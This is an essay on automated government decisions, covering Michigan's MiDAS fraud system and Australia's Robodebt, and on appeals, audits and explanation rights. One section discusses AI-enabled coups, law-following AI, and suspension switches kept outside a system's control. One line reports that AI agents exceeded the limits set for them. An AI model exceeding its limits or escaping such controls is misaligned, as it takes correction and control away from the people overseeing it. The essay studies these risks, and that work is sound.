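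MiDAS was a simple program by today's standards. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The program followed *logic trees*, fixed sequences of tests that the agency wrote and a contractor coded.

| Stage | What the program did | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compared employers' wage reports with claims, and sent a questionnaire if they conflicted | Open a case themselves |
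| Decision | Found fraud if the claimant did not answer in time or chose certain answers | Decide the case using the same logic trees |
| Execution | Demanded payment if there was no appeal within 30 days, then had tax refunds intercepted | Agree payment plans and start taking money from wages |

Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire if they had chosen electronic messages, and 14 if they used paper. The form did not warn them that silence would count as fraud, although a consultancy had advised the agency to include that warning. The program could not judge whether someone had intended to mislead. Some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

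The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming in 2013. The following May, the program posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of

4 × $7,095 = $28,380

Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's notifications and leaving letters in her account unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. Ignoring these messages was careless, but it is not evidence that she committed fraud.

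The agency sent its letters to an old address of Kristen Mendyk's. Its records show her cases changing from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., with each change marked "batch", meaning it was automatic. But the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. Mendyk agreed that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The agency took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds.

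Many of the false accusations came from the way the agency counted income. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. Her employer reports only the quarter's total of $7,000. If the agency spreads this over the quarter, she appears to have earned

$7,000 / 13 ≈ $538

in every week, including the six in which she truthfully reported nothing. The records behind the accusations were also incomplete. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes documents, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system.

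### What the reviews found

The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings and reversed 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93 percent error rate for which MiDAS became known comes from this review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a total of 53,633 flagged cases.

A fuller review ended in August 2017. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the cases involved 49,910 people. Of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, the agency reversed 85 percent. It reversed 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. Together that makes

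0.85 × 40,195 + 0.44 × 22,589 ≈ 44,100

reversals, or 70 percent of the cases reviewed. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges and arrest warrants against 186 people, as Michigan Building Trades' *State drops charges against falsely accused jobless benefits claimants* (2017) reports.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so these figures do not mean that most of the accused had been entitled to their benefits. Someone overpaid in this way might fairly owe the benefit back, but not a penalty of four times as much.

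The fall in the error rate from 85 to 44 percent does not prove that having a person involved helped, because the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, the error rate was terrible, partly because they used the agency's rules, including its method of counting wages. In a partial review of the cases with staff involvement, the averaging of quarterly wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

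Some people inside the agency objected, and a fully automated agency would no longer employ people like them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The District Court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* also records that the director turned off the automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

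### The lawsuits

A federal lawsuit produced the quickest practical result. In a settlement announced in February 2017, Michigan agreed to review the findings and suspend collection under the automated system. The state later passed a law forbidding fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

Claims for damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman protested in time after the agency told him he owed $19,910. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was unresolved. In September the agency declared its own findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. He sued that year, but the state argued first that the claims were too late, and then that people could not claim damages for this kind of violation.

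In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the day the state first took someone's property. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), it ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages when the state violates their right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages in this case under an older one. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

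A $20 million settlement over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system covered people who had paid money, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*). About 3,000 people were to share the money, although the agency said computer errors had led to false accusations against about 40,000 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

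Cahoo's group fared worse in the federal courts. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) summarises an early appeal ruling that let their due process claim proceed. But the trial judge refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused. In 2023 the appeal court held that two senior officials were immune from the claims of the four people who remained. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the agency had not cut off benefits that any of the four were still receiving. It had sent them notices, and they could have appealed before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

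### Why rulers have needed other people

MiDAS removed officials who were reluctant to punish people. The consultancy that advised the agency to warn claimants had also recommended changing a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because it seemed too harsh. Several writers think such reluctance has protected people from their governments throughout history, and that AI could remove it.

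Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which concerns a small group that deliberately seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument about a slower change that nobody needs to plan. The argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. No ruler can govern alone. Collecting taxes, policing streets, fighting wars and running offices take many people.
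2. Those people can refuse an order, delay it or tell others about it.
3. Rulers therefore avoid orders that too many people would refuse, and give the population some of what it wants.
4. AI systems can take over the work.
5. An AI system refuses an order only if somebody has built it to do so.
6. A ruler with enough of these systems can therefore give orders that people would have refused.

People sometimes refuse orders to use force. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But people often obey terrible orders. The historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion of about 500 men whose commander ordered them in 1942 to shoot Jewish civilians. He offered to excuse the older men who did not feel able to do it, but only about a dozen accepted at the time.

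Even rare refusals can matter if an order needs many people. Suppose each person has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing an unlawful order. The chance that nobody does is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

for an order that takes 200 people, and

0.98^5 ≈ 0.90

for one that takes five administrators. Real people influence one another, so refusals come in clusters, and a ruler may simply replace the first few who refuse. The calculation still shows why cutting the number of people involved can matter more than making each of them more obedient.

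The premise about replacement is weaker, because no state can yet do without its soldiers and officials. But a ruler does not have to replace everyone. Automating the benefits office would be enough to cut off opponents' benefits, and in Michigan a program far simpler than today's AI did much of such an office's work.

Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the state's need for money and labour than on people's ability to refuse orders. States have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to provide schooling or political rights. Oil states are a rough comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries richer in oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries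 over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Their finding suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens' taxes, at least for some decades.

Human refusal can also be wrong. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep Black students out of a Little Rock school that federal courts had ordered to admit them. Officials with the power to refuse can block lawful reforms as well as tyrants, so preserving every opportunity for refusal that an old bureaucracy contained would be a mistake.

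### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. It calls agents that would do anything their principals wanted "AI henchmen". The paper describes government as one of the most important places to apply the idea, since an AI official without this limit could do things that a human official would refuse to do.

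The proposal addresses the premise that machines do not refuse. It could also improve on human officials, who may be frightened, ignorant of the law or eager for promotion. But somebody has to decide what is unlawful, and that can be hard, as the Michigan case shows. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency's director that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. MiDAS would have carried on if it had followed the agency's reading of the law, whereas under the department's reading a federal official's email would have stopped a state program before the department issued its formal findings in November.

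Leaving the question to the ruling system gives it a power that no ordinary official has, because its reading would apply to every case at once. Leaving it to the government's lawyers protects nobody from the government. The developer could settle it in training, but then a private company would have a veto over the state. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that AI agents will help to shape the rules that govern them. A system that drafts and interprets the law can make its own actions lawful by changing the law. A ruler with 51 votes may also be able to legalise an order before giving it.

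A narrower version seems more workable. The system would refuse an order that plainly violated a short published list of rules, for example by defying a final court judgment or stopping a benefit without notice. It would hold doubtful orders and send them to an outside body. Refusal must also leave people's situation unchanged. A benefit system that responded to a doubtful order by halting all its work would stop the payments it was supposed to protect.

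A law-following system would still not protect people from a cruel law that parliament had properly passed. A caseworker who thinks a rule is wrong can quietly overlook a claimant's extra shift, but the system would report it. The design also has to work under pressure, and in 2026 several developers reported that AI agents had gone beyond the limits set for them.

### Court orders that the system has to carry out

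Suppose a court orders the agency to restore 9,000 benefits. If the ruling system calculates and sends every payment, the agency can obey only by instructing the system to restore them. The system might misread the judgment or restore the wrong people's benefits, and no official could pay the right people another way. Courts have always had a version of this problem. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that judges depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. But the threat of prison for contempt, which a judge can use against an official, has no effect on a program. The judge can still punish the official, but this is unfair and achieves little if she has no means of complying.

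Debra Singleton had been in charge of collection in Michigan since 1999, but according to the court she "lacked the power to stop collection proceedings". MiDAS sent the monthly notices and intercepted tax refunds automatically. If claimants called her unit to question a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

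**Separate payment channels.** The treasury could hold the only keys to the payment system, so that the ruling system could request a change but not make one. The treasury would keep paying each claimant last month's amount until it received a valid request to change it. If a court restored someone's benefit, the treasury could act on the judgment without waiting for a request from the ruling system.

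Separating decisions from enforcement achieves little if the enforcing body accepts every request. MiDAS requested tax refunds from the tax authorities rather than holding them itself, yet Bauserman still lost his refund while his protest was unresolved. The treasury needs conditions it can check itself, such as proof that the agency sent a notice and confirmation from the appeals body that no appeal is pending. It should also limit volume, so that if the system normally stops 20 benefits a day, a request to stop 300 waits until a person has looked into it.

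**Suspension.** The Albanian court's principle that institutions must be able to suspend a system does not specify which part of the work must stop. Michigan switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, but the agency kept taking money from Mendyk until July 2016 for debts the system had already created. A useful suspension order must stop both new decisions and the enforcement of past ones.

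The switch also has to be outside the system's control. If the treasury can cancel the system's access to payments, it does not need the system's cooperation. Several bodies, such as a court, the audit office and the agency's head, should each be able to use the switch, because any one of them may be slow or have a reason to ignore a problem. Since any of them could then cause a lot of disruption, a suspension might lapse after two weeks unless a court confirmed it. Long suspensions also cause problems. LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a 2025 settlement of a dispute over pandemic overpayments let Michigan's unemployment agency resume collection for the first time in years, including from people who had committed fraud.

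**Manual fallback.** A suspension power is hard to use if nobody can do the work by hand. At five minutes a case, the benefit agency would need 250 officials to make 20,000 decisions a day. If the treasury keeps paying last month's amounts, however, staff have to decide only new claims and changes of circumstances. If those make up a tenth of the total, the number of officials needed is

(2,000 × 5) / 400 = 25

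New claims would probably take longer than five minutes, so 25 is a minimum. The state would also overpay some people whose income had risen, and would have to recover the money or write it off.

Those officials also need practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest moments while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. The agency could have staff decide a few hundred real cases by hand each week and run the whole office without the system for one day twice a year. The officials also need readable case files and a way to pay people that does not depend on the suspended software. The agency could not realistically buy a new system in an emergency. Michigan expected its replacement to be fully working in 2025, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update*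 says the part that handles benefits is due later in 2026.

Delaying enforcement is often the simplest protection. Under its 2017 settlement, Michigan agreed to keep delaying collection while a fraud finding is under appeal, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The same rule would have protected Bauserman's refund, provided the collection program had access to a record of his protest.

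Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the share of its decisions that are wrong, *h* the harm that a delay prevents in each of those cases, and *c* the cost of delaying a correct decision. Waiting does more good than harm if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *c*

With an error rate of 5 percent, *h* has to be more than 19 times *c*. Collecting an old debt easily passes this test, because waiting three months costs the state little more than the interest. Stopping a current benefit is a closer case. Each month's delay costs the state a payment it may never recover, but a claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose her home. The delay also has to last until someone has heard her case, or it only postpones the loss.

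A delay also protects only people who know about it. Cahoo had months between the finding and any attempt to collect, but she had not read the agency's letters, which were in an account she no longer used. The appeal court still counted those months in the officials' favour. An agency that gets no answer should write to another address, telephone or send someone round before it treats silence as consent, and it should certainly not treat silence as proof of fraud.

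## Appeals against the system's decisions

A delay before enforcement gives a claimant time to appeal, which means asking someone else to decide her case again. For the appeal to help, she has to find out that the agency has made a decision, learn the reason, see the evidence, put her case to a new decision-maker and get back what she lost. If the same mistake affected other people, someone also has to correct their cases. An agency whose AI system runs this procedure can let everyone appeal and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

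### One claimant's appeal

Suppose a claimant who earns 1,400 a month receives two monthly wages in December, and the system stops her benefit. The same system chooses where to send the notice, records it as delivered and starts the 30-day appeal period. If the notice goes to an online account she no longer opens, the record will show that she had 30 days to appeal and did nothing.

The notice should also tell her that a program made the decision, so she knows that other people may have the same problem. Governments often fail to do this. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

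Suppose the notice reaches her and gives the reason as "income above 1,500". This is correct under the agency's guidance, but her payslips show 1,400, so she can't tell what to dispute. A useful notice would explain that the system counted two wages, paid on 1 and 31 December, because the guidance counts wages on the day they arrive.

She then asks for the evidence. If the system compiles the file, it will probably include the two payment dates and the total it used. It may leave out the month each wage was for, because it treated that as irrelevant. The reviewer then won't see that the second wage was for January unless she thinks to send her payslip.

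If the same model reviews the appeal under the same guidance, it will usually repeat its answer unless the person appealing supplies something new. A model from another supplier may not be much more independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If the agency's guidance misreads the statute, a human reviewer who has to follow it will repeat the mistake too, so whoever hears the appeal must be free to decide that the guidance is wrong.

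When a person wins an appeal, somebody still has to make the system act on the ruling. An Australian welfare adviser described a client with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment of a debt that a tribunal was still reviewing, even though the agency had noted on her record that recovery was on hold. Staff eventually explained that the computer was making the calls and that they could not override it.

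### How many mistakes appeals can reach

Suppose the system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong, and 4 percent of the people it wronged appeal. For simplicity, nobody else does. That gives

0.04 × 5,000 = 200 appeals

An independent reviewer who corrects 80 percent of these mistakes fixes 160, while a reviewer that uses the same model and corrects 20 percent fixes 40. The difference matters a great deal to 120 people, but at least 4,840 mistakes remain either way.

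The agency could also defend the system by citing the low share of decisions overturned on appeal. With the independent reviewer, that share would be only 0.16 percent, although the true error rate is 5 percent. With the weaker reviewer, it would be 0.04 percent, so a worse appeal procedure would make the system look more accurate.

Far more people benefit if a successful appeal leads to the correction of similar cases. Suppose early wages caused 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes, and one ruling obliges the agency to find and correct all of them. The other 2,000 mistakes produce 80 appeals, of which the independent reviewer upholds 64. The number left is

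5,000 − 3,000 − 64 = 1,936

The law could require an agency that loses such an appeal either to challenge the ruling in a higher court or to apply it to everyone in the same position. Agencies have sometimes done neither. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration obeyed some appeal court rulings only for the claimants who had won them. It argued that courts in different regions disagreed and that it needed one national policy, but an agency that wants a single rule can ask a higher court for one.

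### How much procedure the state owes

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of error in the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. It held that the later hearing was enough, partly because these cases depended mainly on doctors' written reports. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home and that the family had been sleeping in one bed.

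The Court did not reduce its test to a formula, but its core is roughly that a safeguard is due if

*d* × *h* > *c*

where *d* is the reduction in the error rate, *h* the harm from a mistake and *c* the cost of the safeguard per case. If a telephone call costs the agency 20 and cuts the error rate from 5 percent to 3 percent, it is worth making whenever wrongly losing the benefit does more than 1,000 worth of harm. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test gives no weight to a person's interest in taking part in decisions about her own life.

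The error rate is also hard to establish. In Eldridge's case, the reversal rate was 58.6 percent for decisions appealed after an internal review, but 3.3 percent overall. An agency will prefer the lower figure. A claimant would have a stronger argument than Eldridge if the benefit were one that people need to live on, because in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court required a hearing before officials stopped someone's welfare.

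Danielle Citron's proposal of *technological due process* adapts these ideas to software. She argues that courts weighing the cost of examining a program should count everyone its faults affect. Suppose an expert examination of the benefit system costs 50,000. A court is unlikely to order one over a single lost monthly payment, but if the examination exposes a fault that affects 3,000 people, the cost is about 17 per person.

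Citron also proposed that systems keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can give people proper notice. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. These proposals date from 2008 and suit programs whose rules are in code. An audit trail for a language model can preserve its instructions and all its inputs, but it may contain no rule that explains the result. The hearing officers' duty to explain their reliance applies to both kinds of system and is probably easier to adopt.

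### Robodebt

The agency running Australia's Robodebt scheme lost hundreds of appeals without changing its practice. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple data-matching, not AI. Like Michigan's program, it averaged people's income, but over a year instead of a quarter. It took the annual figure reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings the person had declared while on benefits.

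When annual income is averaged across the year, a student who earned $26,000 in half a year, then claimed benefits and correctly declared no earnings for the other half, would appear to have hidden $13,000. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the method particularly misrepresented students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. The automated system could reportedly send that many notices in a week. It was faster partly because it left the investigation to the recipients, who had to explain the mismatch or accept a debt calculated from the average. Some needed payslips older than the tax office expected people to keep. Others could not reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal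 Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Warnings on their files that should have protected them had often lapsed.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that a debt calculated by averaging income was unlawful. He made four more such rulings that year. The New Daily (2023) reports his view that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid owing a debt, and that averaging was not strong enough evidence that they owed one. The department did not appeal. The tribunal's first-level hearings were private and it did not publish the decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them.

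The tribunal rejected debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times. A minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives the first figure as 424. On either figure, the government lost nearly four-fifths of these cases. The Royal Commission found that the 114 decisions in the government's favour were made without considering the relevant law. The scheme took money from 381,000 people, or about 700 for every tribunal decision on averaging.

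The manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling. The New Daily (2023) quotes her as saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Divided evenly, that is about 33 decisions per person a year. She had also not read legal advice from 2014 against averaging. In August 2018, outside lawyers gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised.

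Carney's term on the tribunal was not renewed in September 2017. The Commission found too little evidence to infer that the government was trying to prevent scrutiny, and Carney said he was glad to be free to criticise the scheme publicly. But a reviewer whose job depends on the government may reasonably worry about ruling against it.

Deanna Amato's court case finally ended averaging. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the agency had sent letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and taken her tax refund before she knew about the $2,754 debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. The Federal Court called the conclusion that she owed money "irrational", according to Information Age. Another woman's earlier test case had stalled after the government reduced her debt to zero. An agency loses little money by cancelling the debt of anyone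 who sues, and it can go on applying the same rule to everyone else.

### The inquiry and the settlements

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission's preface, reproduced by APRA (2024), describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and lists the appeals tribunal among the institutions that failed to hinder it. This criticism is a little harsh, because the tribunal could cancel a debt but could not make the department running the scheme change its method. In March 2026 the national anti-corruption body found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people.

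In 2021 the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement, which paid $112 million in interest, including legal costs, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* adds that the government accepted declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that officials had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that this evidence led to a new settlement, which replaced the original.

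The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million in compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages $3,800 each. People had to register to receive a share, and little more than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 people affected by the scheme did so, though some of the others may not have been eligible. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

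Money could not repair all of the harm. The people the judge thanked included two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended that the welfare agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputed it, where the law allowed. Officials would tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings, and the tribunal's replacement would publish them. These last two steps would make rulings like Carney's much harder to miss, but would not oblige an agency to apply or appeal them.

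The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle. A public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the attorney-general in charge of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) reports that the government had still not decided how people would appeal, what explanations they would get, which body would supervise agencies or whether contractors would have to comply.

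By November the government had given no date for a draft law, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. A bill from independent member Kate Chaney was still before the House of Representatives. It would require notice and explanations, preserve people's right to review, and make agencies keep the ability to override high-risk systems. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists a public register and a general ban, with exceptions, on automating discretionary judgements.

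The government has been expanding automation. In November 2025 it made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for home care for older people. Human assessors collect the information and the tool sets the level of funding. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower category, and the assessors could not override the result. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their professional judgement, but iTnews reported in July that the lower house had not passed it.

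A second bill, on disability support, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians were absent when the bill passed a vote in August. Three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government was legislating for more automated decisions before it had legislated for appeals against them.

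### The right to an explanation

European law has gone further in requiring reasons for decisions. In the case of an Austrian woman refused a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must also enable her to challenge the decision. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

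This would help both claimants in the benefit example. The first, with an income of 1,470, would learn that she would have kept her benefit at 1,450, which exposes the hidden margin. The second, with two December wages, would learn that she lost a month's money because her employer paid her a day early. But the agency could technically meet the requirement with a less revealing comparison, such as by telling the second claimant that she would have qualified if her income had been 1,300 lower. A claimant should be able to choose which facts to change and ask for the result.

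The Austrian case also shows how slowly such a right can work. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer had a good credit score, and an Austrian court had already ruled, in a decision that could no longer be appealed, that the company owed her more information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling did not know what the company had to do to comply, so the case went to the EU court.

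Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if an official made the final decision, so an agency can't avoid it by having someone approve the system's output. But it doesn't entitle the person to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. It may also have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

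### The right to a human decision

Some people argue that anyone subject to an automated decision should be able to have a human decide instead. Article 22 of the GDPR partly supports this by providing for human intervention in some automated decisions. A human can notice when a rule makes no sense in an unusual case, and is accountable for the result. Many people also feel that being heard by a person is part of being treated with respect.

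The American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no good general justification for such a right. Human officials make mistakes, put people into crude categories and give reasons that are not their real ones. He thought people would gain more from a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets proper standards of accuracy and fairness.

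Evidence on human adjudicators gives some support to Huq's criticism. In a 2007 study of American asylum cases, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88 percent. A machine is unlikely to be less consistent than that, even though language models can change their answers when a question is reworded.

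Consistency has drawbacks too. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 federal judges. The judges tended to respond to how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the model followed precedent. Following precedent would help a claimant with a clear rule on her side, but it might not help the claimant with two December wages, whose best argument is that the official guidance is unreasonable. The model is now old, and one invented appeal is weak evidence of how newer models would handle thousands of benefit cases.

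People's sense of fairness may also depend only partly on who decides. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that Americans rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but that offering a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to understand could offset much of the gap.

Huq is probably right about first decisions. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a rushed caseworker, requiring the caseworker harms the people the requirement is meant to protect. The case for a human is stronger on appeal, because somebody outside the system must be able to conclude that the rule itself is wrong. Carney reached that conclusion, although the members who made the other 114 decisions did not. Human appeals would also take little time in the invented scheme. If each of the 200 appeals took three hours, people would spend 600 hours on them for every 100,000 decisions.

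### Using AI to help people appeal

The low cost depends on hardly anyone appealing, and AI could change that. An AI assistant could read a claimant's letter and bank statement, notice the payment on 31 December, explain the problem in her own language and draft the appeal. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and some other disputes online, already offers a simpler version of this help. A free question-and-answer tool explains people's legal position and gives them the forms they need, and a human tribunal member decides the disputes that the parties cannot settle.

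If such help raised the share of wronged claimants who appeal from 4 percent to 40 percent, they would file 2,000 appeals, and an independent reviewer would fix 1,600 mistakes instead of 160. But if 2 percent of the 95,000 people with correct decisions also appealed, they would add 1,900 cases. The tribunal would then have 3,900 appeals to hear instead of 200. Unless the government paid for more reviewers, claimants might wait years or get a hearing too short to be useful.

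AI could do part of that work if it were allowed to grant appeals but not refuse them. It could restore a benefit at once when the records showed that an employer had reported the same wage twice, and send every doubtful case to a person. An auditor would need to check a sample of the cases it granted, since some people would learn what evidence it accepted.

The claimant's assistant should not come from the agency, and preferably should not use the agency's model. If the assistant interpreted the guidance the same way as the system, it might tell her she had no case, and she would give up before any independent person had seen her case. An advice charity or a legal aid body could run the assistant, with a duty to keep what she told it confidential.

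AI could also sort past rulings. A model could have grouped the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year by legal issue, so that the manager, who could not read them all, could see that the tribunal kept ruling against averaging. The department could still have ignored the pattern unless the law required it to appeal the rulings or stop averaging.

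## Auditors and oversight bodies

In the invented benefit scheme, 96 percent of the people the system wronged never appealed. An audit can still find their cases, because auditors choose which decisions to examine without waiting for a complaint. They can also examine the system itself, including its code, its instructions and the list of people who can change it. An audit office can do this only if the government cannot abolish, underfund or ignore it.

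### What an overseer needs

| What the oversight body needs | How it can lose it |
|---|---|
| Appointments and money that the government cannot withdraw | A minister dismisses the chief auditor, leaves the post empty or cuts the budget |
| Access to live records, the model, its instructions and the staff | The agency hands over summaries, or a supplier's contract forbids inspection |
| Staff who understand the system | Suppliers hire them away, or the auditors come to rely on the supplier's explanations |
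| Power to compel change | The body can only recommend, and the agency accepts the advice without acting on it |

Losing any one of these can make an audit useless. To find the hidden margin of 50 in the benefit system, auditors need the payment records and a copy of the program, and at least one auditor must be able to read the program. Even after they find that it stops benefits at 1,450, the claimants get their money back only if somebody can order the agency to pay.

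The Netherlands protects its auditors' posts unusually well. Members of its Court of Audit, which examines the central government's spending and performance, hold office until they retire, and the government must choose them from a list that the lower house of parliament draws up. But the Court can only report its findings and recommend changes.

### The dismissed inspectors general

American inspectors general work inside federal agencies and investigate waste, fraud and misconduct. They report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The president can dismiss them but must give Congress 30 days' notice. During his first term, Donald Trump dismissed some of them and gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime.

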